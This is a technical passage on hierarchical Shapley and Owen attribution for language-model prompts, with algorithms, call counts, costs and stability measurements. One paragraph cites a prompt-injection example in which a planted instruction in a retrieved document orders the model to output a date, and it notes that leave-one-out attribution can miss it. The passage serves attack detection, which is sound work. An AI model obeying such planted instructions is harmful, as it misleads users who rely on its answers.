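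A boundary can also split an effect between two spans. If v is 1 when both parts are present and 0 otherwise, two separate spans get 1/2 each, while a joint span gets 1. In a long text with many moderate scores, the two halves are easier to overlook. Examining them also takes more calls, since scoring the words in one 20-word span takes 21 calls per pass and scoring the words in two takes 42.

In both examples, the boundary changes only the span scores. With three or more interacting parts, it can also change the scores of the parts, as it did for the three clues.

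Words that belong together aren't always adjacent. Chen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *PE*, give the example of "Even" and "sorrow" in "Even in moments of sorrow, certain memories can evoke happiness". In a lease, a definition and the clause that relies on it may be pages apart, too far for any reasonable span to cover both. But the Owen formula doesn't require a player's text to be contiguous, so a user who knows about such a link can make the two passages a single player.

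### Trees fitted to the data

Two studies have tested whether a hierarchy should follow the content of the input. Both are about images, so they are only indirect evidence for text.

Rashid and colleagues compared a fitted tree with a grid. The grid method halves each rectangle along its longer side, whatever the picture shows. The fitted tree starts from single pixels and repeatedly merges two neighbouring regions, preferring mergers that produce small, compact regions of uniform colour. Both methods then divide the highest-scoring regions until they have used 100, 500 or 1,000 model calls.

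The fitted trees did better on average across seven experiments with different models and image collections, but there were exceptions. In the first experiment, for example, the grid was slightly better on a test that restores the highest-scoring pixels first and measures how quickly the model's output recovers. Twenty people also ranked explanations from four methods by usefulness. They put the fitted tree first in 51% of cases and the grid first in 6%.

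The cleanest comparison used an artificial model whose output is the proportion of an object's pixels that are present. This model is additive, so the exact scores are the same for every hierarchy, and the trees can differ only in how quickly their estimates approach those scores. The fitted tree was more accurate at all three budgets, and the grid needed far more calls to match it. This is good evidence that a fitted tree saves calls, but it doesn't show that the scores are better when pixels interact, which is when the choice of hierarchy changes the exact scores.

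The saving also depends on objects having a fairly uniform colour. When Rashid and colleagues left colour out of the merging rule, the best overlap between the explanation and the object's outline fell by 24%. Text has no equally simple signal of which parts belong together. Topic or vocabulary might work for grouping passages, but neither would link "not" to "sublet".

Zhou and colleagues propose a consistency condition, under which a model that recognizes a category in a small region must also recognize it in every larger region containing it. A grid can violate this condition when it puts a dog's face into a rectangle full of background clutter. They therefore start from regions enclosed by visible edges and merge neighbours for which the model gives similar outputs. Their proof that this method satisfies the condition assumes that the output for a merged region is about the average of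 the outputs for its parts. They compare the segmentations only through example heatmaps, without scores.

The averaging assumption often fails on text. The span "evidence of cancer" suggests a diagnosis, but "no evidence of cancer" rules it out. A hierarchy that puts the first span inside the second violates this assumption, even though the grouping is correct. Merging spans with similar outputs has trouble with the three clues. Each clue alone gives a value of 0, so the outputs don't show which clues belong together.

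The evidence from text is less direct. *PE* reproduces results from a 2020 paper by Jin and colleagues in which hierarchies based on dependency parses helped identify the important words in reviews. *PE* builds its own trees from estimates of grammar, meaning and each word's effect on a classifier. But its main test removes the highest-scoring single words, so it evaluates the word scores and not the tree.

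Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared their linguistic units with SHAP's partition explainer on eight combinations of model and dataset. Their method did better on seven of the eight in a deletion test that removed up to 20% of the tokens. But it also used a different scoring rule, so the linguistic units may not be the reason for the better results. A fair test would change only the tree and keep the model, the scoring rule and the number of calls the same. Until such a test shows that something more elaborate works better, the text's own boundaries seem the best default, mainly because people can check them.

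### How many levels, and how many parts in each

Suppose a prompt has 10 documents, each with 5 sentences of 20 words, for 1,000 words in all. The program scores the documents, opens one to score its sentences, then opens one of those sentences to score its words. One pass at each level takes 10 calls for the documents, 6 for the sentences and 21 for the words, or 37 in total. The sentence and word levels each need one extra call to compute v just before the open span enters.

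Using more levels reduces the number of calls but puts stricter limits on the order of entry. One way to measure the effect of these limits is to suppose the answer needs three particular words equally. Like the lease's definition, ban and exception, these words get equal credit only if a single division puts them into three different parts. The last column shows how many of all possible three-word sets get equal credit.

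| Hierarchy | Levels | Calls for one pass at each level | Sets of three words with equal credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 words | 1 | 1,000 | 100% |
| 50 sentences × 20 words | 2 | 71 | 94% |
| 10 documents × 5 sentences × 20 words | 3 | 37 | 73% |
| 10 documents × 5 sentences × 4 phrases × 5 words | 4 | 27 | 73% |
| Binary tree | 10 | 29 | 0% |

The percentages are rough because the words that matter in a real text aren't scattered at random. Still, the first grouping accounts for nearly all of the saving. The binary tree needs slightly more calls than the four-level hierarchy.

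A practical rule is to add a level only where the text has a real boundary, and to aim for 5 to 20 parts in each group. A group with many more than 20 parts is worth dividing further. Splitting a smaller group saves few calls and further restricts the orders that can be sampled.

For this prompt, the rule gives 10 documents of 5 sentences each, with 20 words per sentence. Ten documents are few enough to score exactly, with 1,024 calls. Scoring the sentences of one document exactly would take another 15,360 calls, since each of the 512 combinations of the other documents needs 30 partial combinations of sentences. Sampling takes fewer calls for sentences and words. With 100 passes, it takes at most 600 calls for the sentences of one document and 2,100 for the words of one sentence. The total is about 3,700 calls, compared with 100,000 for 100 passes over single words.

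Two situations justify departing from this. If two sentences in one document probably interact with a third in another document, leaving out the document level treats all three alike but takes about twice as many calls per pass. If the text is full of negations and exceptions, phrases are better than words as the lowest level because they can keep "may not sublet" in one piece. A hierarchy of 10 × 5 × 4 then takes 21 calls for one pass at each level.

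## Refining only the important spans and the time it saves

The call counts for the prompt of 10 documents, 50 sentences and 1,000 words apply to a program that is told in advance which document and sentence to divide. In practice, the program has to use its own scores to choose them. *Refinement* means scoring large spans first, choosing some of them by a rule, and dividing only those into smaller players. The rule matters because words in a span that isn't divided never get their own scores.

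### TextGenSHAP step by step

Enouen and colleagues set out the algorithm of TextGenSHAP for two levels, documents and tokens:

1. Shuffle the documents and add them whole, one at a time, calling the model after each. Whenever the generated answer changes, give one count to the document that changed it. Repeat for T orders.
2. Divide each document's count by T and select the documents that reach a threshold.
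3. Draw T new orders of the documents. When the turn of a selected document comes, shuffle its tokens and add them one at a time, with a model call after each. Add every other document whole.

Their experiments add a sentence level and use thresholds of 10% and 30%.

The first step uses counts in place of the usual changes in v. The model decodes greedily, always taking the most likely next token, so each coalition produces a single answer. That answer has a value of 1, and all others have 0. In one of the paper's examples, the correct answer is Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen and the runner-up is Marie Curie. If a document changes the answer from Curie to Röntgen, the value for Röntgen rises by 1 and the value for Curie falls by 1. TextGenSHAP keeps only the rise. Each answer has its own scores, so a user can also look up which passage suggested Curie.

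TextGenSHAP ignores negative changes, so it can inflate an answer's total and hide the effect of a misleading document. Suppose five documents are added one at a time and the model answers Curie, Curie, Röntgen, Curie, Röntgen. Ordinary changes for Röntgen would be +1 for the third document, −1 for the fourth and +1 for the fifth, a total of 1. TextGenSHAP gives one count each to the third and fifth, a total of 2. In general, the counts for the final answer add up to one plus the number of times the model switched away from that answer. The fourth document, which misled the model, scores zero for Röntgen rather than −1, although it does get a count for Curie.

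The answer can also change and change back as the tokens of an opened document enter, so some tokens receive counts even though the document as a whole did not change the answer. Token counts can therefore add up to more than the document's count, whereas the Owen values of tokens always add up to the score of their span.

The published pseudocode needs a few corrections. It starts each order with an empty string as the current answer, so the first document always gets a count, even if the model would have given the same answer with no documents. With ten documents, this alone gives each one a score of about 10%, which is the lower of the two thresholds. One extra model call on the empty prompt fixes this. The pseudocode also tests whether a position in the order is on the list of selected documents, when it should test the document at that position. Finally, closed documents collect counts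 in both rounds and opened ones only in the first, so the program has to divide the counts by 2T for closed documents and by T for opened ones.

### Closed documents still take part

Leaving most documents closed doesn't distort the scores of tokens in the open ones when scores are based on ordinary changes in v, because a token's Owen value includes or excludes every other span as a whole. If documents 1 and 2 are both open, closing document 2 removes the calls to v made partway through it but leaves the coalitions around document 1 unchanged, so the token scores in document 1 keep the same expected value.

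This argument relies on two conditions. The first is that the tokens of an open span stay together in the order. If the program instead places them individually among the closed spans, it estimates a different quantity. In the three-clue game, the total for the sentence with clues a and b would drop from 1 to 2/3 just because the program opened it. MExGen, a multi-level method by Monteiro Paes and colleagues, does mix sentences and phrases in this way, but its scoring rules remove only a few units at a time and aren't meant to estimate Owen values.

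The second condition is that closed spans stay in the text given to the model. *AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024) speeds up leave-one-out scoring by scoring paragraphs, keeping the best fraction, and deleting the rest before scoring sentences. This saves more computation, because every later call processes a shorter text, but the scores then apply only to that shorter text. In the three-clue game, removing the sentence with a and b lowers the value by 1 and removing c does not change it, so the method would delete c. Clues a and b would then each score 1, because both would be necessary, whereas each scores 0 in the full prompt.

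The fresh orders in TextGenSHAP's third step also avoid a bias that comes from choosing documents by their first-round scores. After 100 orders, a document with a true score of 25% has a standard error of about 4 percentage points. It reaches a 30% threshold by luck about 15% of the time, and its first-round score is then at least 5 points too high. Scores from new orders don't have this bias, so it is better to use the first round's scores to choose the documents and report only the second round's.

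### Counting the calls

With ten documents of 100 tokens each and T = 100, the first round needs 10 calls per order, or 1,000 in all. If one document passes the threshold, each order in the second round needs 9 calls for the closed documents and 100 for the tokens of the open one, or 10,900 calls across all orders. The two rounds total 11,900 calls. Input costs below again assume deletion, no caching and Claude Fable 5.2's standard rate.

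| Method | Model calls | Input cost |
|---|---|---|
| Flat sampling | 100,000 | $400 |
| Two levels, one document opened | 11,900 | $48 |
| Two levels, three documents opened | 31,700 | $128 |
| Two levels, all ten opened | 101,000 | $405 |
| Three levels, one document and one of its five sentences opened | 5,700 | $24 |

The three-level version makes 1,000 calls for the documents, 100 × (9 + 5) = 1,400 for the sentences and 100 × (9 + 4 + 20) = 3,300 for the words. For two levels, with p documents of t tokens and k of them opened, the number of calls is

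T · (2p + k(t − 1)).

Most of the calls therefore come from the second term, which the threshold controls. If the documents' scores add up to 1 and none is negative, at most three can reach 30%, so 31,700 calls is the worst case. With a threshold of 10%, all ten could qualify, and the program would then make slightly more calls than flat sampling.

Skipping the calls for closed spans, as in the earlier counts, lowers the three-level total from 5,700 to 3,700.

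Refining only the important spans saves more on longer texts. Suppose a 100,000-token text has 100 documents, each with 50 sentences of 20 tokens. Opening one document and one of its sentences takes 17,200 calls if the program skips unnecessary calls, compared with 10 million for flat sampling. The model still reads about 865 million tokens, because each call contains half of the text on average. That costs about $7,000 with Fable 5.2, compared with $4 million for flat sampling. With Claude Haiku 5.5, it costs about $86.

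### Other rules for choosing what to open

TextGenSHAP's threshold is absolute: a span needs a certain share of the orders. MExGen uses a relative one. Monteiro Paes and colleagues first rescale the scores ξ so that the lowest becomes −1 and the highest becomes 1:

ψₛ = 2 · (ξₛ − min ξ)/(max ξ − min ξ) − 1.

The program then opens each span that is among the k highest-scoring and whose rescaled score ψ reaches a threshold. For a small summarization model, k is 3 and the threshold is about 1/3, which is two-thirds of the way from the lowest score to the highest. If five sentences score 0.40, 0.30, 0.20, 0.05 and 0.05, their rescaled scores are 1, 0.43, −0.14, −1 and −1, so the program opens the first two. For larger models, it drops the threshold and opens the top quarter of the sentences. For questions about a single paragraph, it opens only the top sentence.

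Limiting k makes the amount of computation predictable. But the highest-scoring span always has ψ = 1, so the program refines at least one span even if every score is noise. Spans with strongly negative scores fall at the bottom of the scale, so the thresholded version of this rule never refines them, even though a sentence that made the model's answer less likely may interest a user more than any other.

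The partition explainer in the SHAP library uses a limit on calls instead of a threshold. According to SHAP's *_partition.py*, it keeps a queue of spans, each paired with a *context*, the tokens already present when the span is added to the text. For each entry, it has computed how much v changes when the span joins that context. It picks the entry whose absolute change, multiplied by the context's weight in the Owen value, is largest, and splits that span into its two halves. Each split takes two calls and adds four entries to the queue. When the calls run out, the explainer assigns each remaining entry's change to the unsplit span.

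Rashid and colleagues write in their main text that this rule splits the span with the largest total score, but their pseudocode orders the queue by weight alone, which would split the tree level by level. SHAP's actual rule differs from both, and this can change which spans are split. In the earlier example about subletting, the two changes for "may sublet" cancel, so a rule based on totals would not split that span. SHAP has two entries for it, each with an absolute change of 1 and a weight of 1/2, and soon splits both.

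The default limit is 500 calls. Two are used for the empty and full prompts, and the other 498 allow 249 splits. That is enough to finish a balanced tree of 16 tokens, which takes 170 calls, but not one of 32, which takes 682. In a text of 1,024 tokens, a span seven levels down has 8 tokens, and separating it from the rest in every context takes 127 splits. Isolating even one four-token span this way, one level further down, would take 255 splits. This exceeds the default limit, so users with long texts need to raise it.

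Some entries for a token may reach the bottom of the tree while others stop higher up. The token's printed score then mixes its own effect in some contexts with an equal share of its neighbours' effects in others. SHAP's *fixed_context* option measures every part in only one context. This takes 2,046 calls for all 1,024 tokens instead of 699,050, and the scores still add up, but they are no longer Owen values.

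For users who only want the most important passages, *TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) finds a fixed number of them, K. It divides the text into 2K groups, scores them, keeps the best K, halves each of those, and repeats until every group holds a single passage. For 160 sentences and K = 5, the groups shrink from 16 sentences to 8, 4, 2 and 1. If the scores are Shapley values, sampling one order in each of the five rounds takes 50 calls, compared with 160 for one order of all the sentences. For 1,280 sentences, it takes 80 calls instead of 1,280.

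Their method can't return to a group it has discarded, and TextGenSHAP can't return to a document that missed the threshold. SHAP keeps every unsplit span in a queue, so it can return to one later if no better span is left.

### From twenty hours to fifty minutes

In timings published in 2023, Enouen and colleagues ran two sizes of T5 on a single A100, a data-centre GPU from 2020, with ten documents per question. With 100 permutations, flat sampling took 12 to 20 hours per question. The full method took about an hour for T5-large and less than an hour for the much bigger T5-XXL. With only 10 permutations, the full method cut the time for T5-XXL from about two hours to five minutes. This speed-up of about 24 times is consistent with the figures for 100 permutations if T5-XXL was the model that needed 20 hours.

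The hierarchy produced only part of this gain. The rest came mainly from *speculative decoding*, a way to write answers faster. If a program already has a guess at the answer, the model can check all of its tokens in one pass instead of writing them one at a time. In the usual version, a smaller model makes the guesses. TextGenSHAP takes them from the answers that earlier coalitions produced:

1. Store all the answers so far in a tree, so that answers with the same opening words share a branch.
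2. For a new coalition, run the decoder once over the whole tree. A modified attention mask prevents tokens on one branch from using tokens on another.
3. Follow the model's preferred next token from the root. If the path ends in a complete stored answer, accept it.
4. Otherwise, generate the answer in the normal way and add it to the tree.

The accepted answers are the same ones greedy decoding would have produced. The guesses are often right because many coalitions lead to the same few answers. If an answer has eight tokens and the tree is right 90% of the time, the average number of decoder passes falls from 8 to 1.8.

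How much of the speedup came from the hierarchy and how much from faster decoding depends on how many documents passed the threshold. If the documents resembled the ten in the table above, opening one would reduce the calls by a factor of 8.4, and faster decoding would account for the remaining factor of about 3. Opening three would give factors of 3.2 for the hierarchy and 7.6 for decoding. Opening one sentence at a third level would give 17.5 for the hierarchy and 1.4 for decoding. Speculative decoding would also speed up flat sampling, so comparing the fastest version with plain flat sampling overstates the hierarchy's benefit.

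Guessing the answer also saves less time when the prompt is long and the answer is short. At the H100 speeds given earlier, a call with 7,142 input tokens and a ten-token answer takes about 0.22 seconds, and a correct guess reduces that to about 0.16. For a 100-token answer, a correct guess reduces the time from 0.82 seconds to 0.16. If v is a log-probability, guessing saves no time because the model writes no answer.

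The third technique, *encoder reuse*, gave the largest reported speedup. T5-FiD (Fusion-in-Decoder) has an encoder that processes each document separately and a decoder that draws on all the results. The program can remove a document by hiding its encoding from the decoder, so the encoder runs only once for the whole explanation. The memory this saves lets the program decode many coalitions together. Enouen and colleagues report that the time to score documents fell from several minutes to less than ten seconds. The hierarchy did not contribute to this speedup, because the program scored only whole documents. Removing a single word would change its document's encoding, so the program would have to run the encoder on that document again.

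Most current language models have no separate encoder, so they can reuse stored keys and values only up to the first change in the prompt. *KVShareArena* (2026), a benchmark for reusing stored computation, cites a production service that answers questions from retrieved documents, where exact prefixes could serve only 8% of requests. In a simulated workload, Ikeda and colleagues reused documents wherever they appeared, which raised the share of tokens that came from the cache from 3.3% to 63.9% with the same amount of memory. But if each document's keys and values come from processing it alone, as in T5-FiD, the later documents can't take the earlier ones into account, which changes the model that the scores are supposed to explain.

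Liu and colleagues later timed larger models, with 70 and 72 billion parameters. By combining caching, a hierarchy and a smaller stand-in model, they made their scores more than 300 times faster to compute, and about 30 times faster than generating the response itself. These are leave-one-out scores, which need one call per player instead of one per player per order, so the absolute times don't apply to Shapley values.

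Caching halves the arithmetic. The gain from the hierarchy approaches the number of sentences per paragraph when the text is long. For 10 paragraphs of 5 sentences with 2 paragraphs kept, plain leave-one-out processes 50 × 49 = 2,450 sentences. The hierarchical version processes 10 × 45 = 450 to score the paragraphs and 10 × 9 = 90 to score the sentences in the two that remain. The total is 540, about 4.5 times fewer. Caching raises the gain to about 9-fold, so in a text of this shape the stand-in model would have to supply most of a 300-fold gain.

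Newer hardware has also reduced the hours needed in 2023. An H100 processes about 45,000 tokens a second with a 7-billion-parameter model, so the 50 million tokens of flat sampling in the table would take about 18 minutes with log-probability as the value function. The version with one opened document would take a little over two minutes. Flat sampling is now practical for a text of this size and can be used to check whether refinement missed anything, but it is still impractical for 100,000 tokens.

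### Effects that cancel and facts that repeat

Refinement assumes that an important word makes its span important. Suppose a model has to decide whether a tenant may keep a dog, and one sentence reads "Pets are welcome, but the last tenant's dog caused complaints." If "welcome" raises v by 0.6 and "complaints" lowers it by 0.6, whatever else is in the prompt, adding the whole sentence changes v by zero in every permutation. The program therefore won't refine the sentence at any threshold above zero. Using absolute changes, as SHAP does, or sampling more permutations won't help, because every change is zero. The sentence will look irrelevant to the user, even though two of its words affect the model's decision in opposite directions.

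Refinement can miss two sentences in the same paragraph if their effects cancel, even when the paragraph's score matches the sum of its sentences' effects. On questions that need several documents, Liu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.97 between the effect of removing a paragraph and the sum of the effects of removing its sentences one by one. This supports the idea that a paragraph's total reflects its contents, but it doesn't show that refinement will find sentences that cancel. Their effects sum to zero, so the paragraph also scores zero and the program doesn't examine its sentences.

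One way to check a closed span is to delete a random half of its tokens from the full prompt and see whether v changes. The deleted half has about an even chance of containing exactly one of the two opposing words, in which case v changes by 0.6. Five such checks per document miss the pair about 3% of the time and take only 45 calls for nine closed documents. Deleting random words also damages sentences, so some changes in v will be false positives. Deleting half of a document's sentences avoids this but can't separate two words in the same sentence.

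Cancellation between contexts is easier to detect. If a span lowers v in half of the orders and raises it by the same amount in the other half, its average change is zero but its average *absolute* change is large. The program can also open spans whose average absolute change is large, which requires no extra calls because it has already recorded the changes.

Repetition causes the opposite problem, in which the information matters but no single span gets enough credit for it. Suppose four of ten retrieved documents each contain the answer. Whichever of the four enters first changes the answer, and the other three add nothing. Each scores 25%, which is below a 30% threshold, so the program opens none of them. In general, m copies of a fact score 1/m each, so a 30% threshold misses the fact when there are four or more copies, and a 10% threshold misses it when there are eleven or more. Search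 engines often return several pages with the same fact, so four copies is an ordinary case.

Sampling error also makes the result vary between runs. With 100 orders, at least one of the four documents reaches 30% by chance in more than half of all runs. Two runs with different random seeds can therefore open different documents, or one may open a document while the other opens none.

Leave-one-out does even worse, because it gives every copy a score of zero. Wang and colleagues give an example in which the release date of a television series appears both in a genuine article and in a planted instruction that orders the model to output that date. Removing either one changes the output little, so an investigator using leave-one-out could miss the attack. The same problem affects MExGen on larger models, where Monteiro Paes and colleagues use leave-one-out to decide which sentences to refine.

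With Shapley values, a relative threshold mostly solves the problem. Under MExGen's rule the four documents share the highest score, so all have ψ = 1, and with k = 3 the program opens three of them. SHAP's queue has no threshold, so it reaches the copies as long as calls remain. Wang and colleagues average only the largest changes, for example the top 20%. Each of the four documents changes the answer in 25% of orders, so every change in its top 20% is 1 and its score is 1 instead of 0.25. This also raises the scores of passages that matter only in combination with others. The results are no longer Shapley values, since the four now add up to 4 instead of 1. When v is noisy, the largest changes are also partly due to noise, so these scores are better used to select spans than to report.

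Refining one of the copies is usually enough to find the words that state the fact. Those words share the document's 25%, and they change the answer only in the orders where their document comes before the other three, so only about 25 out of 100 permutations give any information about them.

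## How many samples a stable result needs

Sampled scores change when the program draws different permutations, and with a hierarchy the change can be large because two runs may refine different documents. *Stability* is how closely repeated runs agree. Two common measures are the rank correlation between two runs and the number of players in the top five or ten of both runs.

### Five seeds on two BERT classifiers

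In 2023, Yang and colleagues measured stability on two classifiers built from BERT. One classified Yelp reviews as positive or negative. The other classified pairs of sentences from the MNLI dataset by whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. They scored the tokens in 500 texts from each dataset five times, each with a different random seed, and averaged the agreement over pairs of runs.

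| Method and samples | Yelp: rank correlation | Yelp: top five in common | Yelp: seconds per text | MNLI: rank correlation | MNLI: top five in common | MNLI: seconds per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP, 25 | 0.04 | 0.43 | 1.9 | 0.06 | 0.97 | 0.3 |
| KernelSHAP, 200 | 0.16 | 1.09 | 3.5 | 0.24 | 1.79 | 2.0 |
| KernelSHAP, 2,000 | 0.37 | 2.45 | 33 | 0.52 | 3.19 | 20 |
| KernelSHAP, 8,000 | 0.63 | 3.73 | 123 | 0.76 | 4.08 | 89 |
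| Permutations, 25 | 0.84 | 3.41 | 184 | 0.75 | 3.54 | 128 |

With 200 KernelSHAP samples, two runs on the same review shared about one of their top five tokens. A KernelSHAP sample is a single model call, but a permutation takes about one call per token, so the 25 permutations take about 5,000 calls for a review of 200 tokens.

Permutation sampling still did well for the number of calls it made. For a 40-token sentence pair, 25 permutations take 1,000 calls, and on MNLI they gave a correlation of 0.75, compared with 0.52 from 2,000 KernelSHAP calls. Permutation sampling's long running times probably come from software that makes the calls one at a time. The best method also depends on how stability is measured. On Yelp, 25 permutations gave the more stable ranking overall, but 8,000 KernelSHAP samples agreed slightly better on the top five.

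Results were less stable for longer texts on both datasets, and the decline was already clear at 20 tokens. Yang and colleagues suggest that single words and short phrases can determine a classifier's output. A longer text has more of them, so a fixed number of samples covers each one less well.

They also warn against judging stability by squared error. On Yelp, runs with 25 KernelSHAP samples had a mean squared error that rounds to 0.00, although their rankings were almost unrelated. If 200 tokens have a total score of 1, a typical score is 0.005, and the mean squared difference between two unrelated sets of scores that size is only about 0.00005. Using 200 samples made the rankings slightly more stable but increased the mean squared error to 0.82.

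Yang (2026) reprints the study as a chapter of *Beyond Surface Alignment*. But these sample counts are for BERT, a 2018 model that accepts at most 512 tokens, so they are a poor guide to current models.

### Forecasting stability from a small run

Song, Watson and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence from a newer model in *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, though with far fewer players. They put 15 worked examples in a prompt and scored each by how it changed the log-probability that Qwen3.5-9B gave to a particular response. They did this for 200 responses, using 20 permutations and 301 calls for each. The rankings from 10 of the permutations correlated at 0.73 with the rankings from the other 10.

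That figure can be used to predict the stability of longer runs. Let λ be the error variance of a single permutation divided by the variance of the true scores across players. If two runs of T permutations have independent errors, their expected correlation is approximately

r = T/(T + λ).

This is a form of the Spearman–Brown formula, which psychologists use to predict how much more reliable a longer test would be. A correlation of 0.73 at T = 10 gives λ ≈ 3.7, so two runs of 20 permutations each should correlate at 0.84. Reaching 0.90 would take about 33 permutations per run, and reaching 0.95 would take about 70.

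The KernelSHAP results in the table above provide a test of the formula, because that method's error variance also falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of samples. Given the correlations at 2,000 samples, the formula predicts correlations of 0.70 on Yelp and 0.81 on MNLI at 8,000 samples. The measured values were 0.63 and 0.76, so the predictions were somewhat too high. Given the correlation at 200 samples on Yelp, the formula predicts 0.66 at 2,000, but the measured value was only 0.37. A pilot run whose rankings barely agree is therefore too small to base a forecast on.

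### Coarser questions need fewer permutations

A stable ranking of tokens takes many samples, but many uses don't need one. Enouen and colleagues used document scores to reorder search results so that passages relevant to a question came earlier. They tested this on questions from the Natural Questions and MIRACL datasets, and measured success by the area under the recall curve, which is higher when relevant passages are near the top of the list.

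| Permutations | Natural Questions | MIRACL, original labels | MIRACL, extended labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (search engine's order) | 84.23 | 80.18 | 84.53 |
| 3 | 86.01 | 69.58 | 84.71 |
| 10 | 87.50 | 74.52 | 85.39 |
| 30 | 88.31 | 76.71 | 85.97 |
| 100 | 88.53 | 77.33 | 86.43 |

On Natural Questions, 10 permutations gave about three-quarters of the improvement that 100 gave, and 30 gave 95%. But with MIRACL's original labels, the reordered list was worse than the search engine's at every number of permutations. Enouen and colleagues attribute this to the labels, which cover only ten passages per question, so a relevant passage without a label counts as a mistake. With their extended labels, the reordered list was better than the search engine's. But they produced those labels with T5-XXL, which is related to the models they were explaining, so the labels may favour passages that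 are useful to such models.

A variant based on Banzhaf values, with each passage present in only 10% of the coalitions, scored higher with 10 permutations than the Shapley version did with 100. It reached 88.61 on Natural Questions and 81.39 on MIRACL's original labels. One likely reason is that when most passages are absent, a passage with the answer seldom appears alongside a copy that would split the credit. For this use, the choice of coalitions affected the scores more than adding permutations beyond the first ten did.

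Reordering tolerates few permutations because it doesn't matter which of two equally useful passages comes first. Suppose v is 0 or 1 and exactly one player changes the answer in each permutation. If two players have true scores p and q, the difference between their recorded changes has a variance of p + q − (p − q)². Putting them in the right order with 95% probability therefore takes about

T = 2.7 · [p + q − (p − q)²]/(p − q)²

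permutations. For two documents with scores of 0.30 and 0.05, that is about 12. For two tokens with scores of 0.012 and 0.010, it is about 15,000. The second comparison is also less useful, since hardly any decision depends on which of those tokens ranks higher.

Finding a single decisive passage is even easier. *TokenShapley* (2025) reports a test with 500 prompts of about 5,000 tokens, each a list of keys and values from which the model had to retrieve one value. ContextCite, which scores parts of the context using random subsets of it, located the right entry 83% of the time for Llama 3 and 81% for Mistral with 8 samples. With 64 samples, it was right every time for both models. An exact text search would also have found every entry, so passing this test is the minimum to expect of a scoring method.

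*Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) scores whole documents with KernelSHAP, using 10 calls per document, or all 2ⁿ coalitions of the n documents if that is fewer. It also notes that accuracy falls substantially when there are few samples. Ten documents would take 100 calls, about as many as 10 permutations need. That is a reasonable starting point for choosing documents, but too few calls to rank documents with similar scores.

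### What 6,000 calls buy

The 1,000-token prompt from the previous section shows how a fixed budget trades coverage for accuracy. About 6,000 calls, or $24 of input with Claude Fable 5.2, pay for 6 flat permutations. They also pay for 100 permutations at each of three levels if the program opens one document and one of its sentences. If a word's changes have the same variance σ² in both schemes, its standard error is

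- σ/√6 ≈ 0.41σ with flat sampling
- σ/√100 = 0.10σ with the hierarchy.

The hierarchy's error is about a quarter as large. Grouping can increase the variance, but the variance would have to grow about 17-fold to cancel this advantage. In the three-clue game, it grew by at most an eighth.

Flat sampling estimates Shapley values for all 1,000 tokens, whereas the hierarchy gives word scores only for the 20 words in the opened sentence, and those scores estimate Owen values. But six permutations give little information about most tokens. A word that changes the answer in 5% of orders has a 74% chance of changing it in none of the six and getting an estimated score of zero. With 100 permutations, that chance is 0.6%.

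The hierarchy's smaller error is useful only if the program opens the right sentence. The program chooses which sentence to open using scores from earlier rounds, which have their own errors.

### Documents close to the threshold

Suppose the program opens every document that changes the answer in at least 10% of the sampled orders. A document with a true share of 12% should pass, and one with a true share of 5% should not. The probabilities of error follow from the binomial distribution:

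| Permutations | Misses the 12% document | Opens the 5% document |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 28% | 40% |
| 100 | 23% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 2% | Under 0.1% |

Increasing the number of permutations from 10 to 100 hardly reduces the misses. With 10, a single change is enough to reach the threshold, so the test opens many documents that it should leave closed. With 100, it needs ten changes, and the 12% document produces only twelve on average, so it can still fall short. The extra permutations mainly avoid calls inside unimportant documents.

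The program can reduce misses with fewer extra calls by also opening documents up to one standard error below the threshold. At a 10% share and 100 permutations, the standard error is 3 percentage points, so the program would open documents with at least seven changes. It would then miss the 12% document only 4% of the time, with no more calls in the first round, but it would open the 5% document 23% of the time instead of 3%. Opening an unimportant document wastes calls, but leaving an important one closed loses all its word scores, so the lower threshold is usually better.

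With ten documents, the program can avoid the problem by evaluating all 1,024 coalitions, which takes about as many calls as sampling 100 permutations. Enumeration is impractical with 50 documents, so the threshold needs this kind of margin.

### Random answers

Random decoding is a second source of error. Sampling more permutations and sampling more answers per coalition both reduce this error, but by different amounts for the same budget.

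Storing one answer per coalition makes the scores add up but understates the randomness. Naudot and colleagues point out that averaging several answers reduces the noise, but the scores still may not add up if the program draws new answers each time a coalition recurs. A program can reduce the noise and make the scores add up by averaging several answers once per coalition, then storing and reusing the average.

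In another test, gpt-4.1-mini named a disease from a list of 4 to 10 symptoms, with the temperature, which controls the randomness of the output, set to a low 0.2. As the number of symptoms grew, the scores from stored answers agreed steadily with those from fresh answers, whereas leave-one-out's agreement fluctuated. The prompts were a few lines long, so the test illustrates the theory but doesn't show how large the noise is on long documents.

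The size of the effect can be worked out if one knows the variance τ² of v for a single coalition. Each recorded change is the difference between two calls, so random answers add 2τ² to its variance. If the program averages m answers per coalition and draws new ones in every permutation, the variance of a score after T permutations is

(σ² + 2τ²/m)/T.

Doubling T, the number of permutations, halves both terms, while doubling m, the number of answers per prompt, reduces only the second. Either change doubles the number of calls, so it is better to sample new permutations. The exception is when extra answers take little additional compute, for example on one's own server, where the model can read a long prompt once and write several short answers to it.

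This noise is much more harmful for tokens than for documents. With τ = 0.1, it adds 2τ² = 0.02 to the variance σ² of each sample. A document that changes the answer in a quarter of the orders has σ² ≈ 0.19, so the noise raises the number of permutations needed by about 11%. A token that changes the answer in one order out of a thousand has σ² ≈ 0.001, so the same noise multiplies the number by 21. When the value function is log-probability, the program keeps the answer fixed and avoids this noise, which is a good reason to prefer log-probability for token scores.

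Stored answers need care when a coalition recurs often. Every permutation ends with the full prompt, so an unusual stored answer for that prompt affects all the scores. With ten documents, each score absorbs about a tenth of the error in v(N). Drawing 20 answers each for the full and empty prompts takes 38 extra calls, and the spread of those answers also estimates τ directly.

*Shapley in Context* (2026) shows how random answers affect a ranking when there is no sampling error. It used ChatGPT-5.2 to rate the risks that companies describe in their annual reports, on a scale from 0 to 10. The players were the six or seven headings of the risk section, few enough for exact Shapley values, and the calculation was repeated 30 times. For Silicon Valley Bank's 2022 report, the average scores were:

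| Heading | Average score | Average shift in rank |
|---|---|---|
| Credit | 4.04 | 0 |
| Market and liquidity | 2.75 | 0 |
| Operational | 1.02 | 0.97 |
| Legal, compliance and regulatory | 1.01 | 0.67 |
| Strategic, reputational and other | 0.96 | 1.03 |
| General | 0.22 | 0 |

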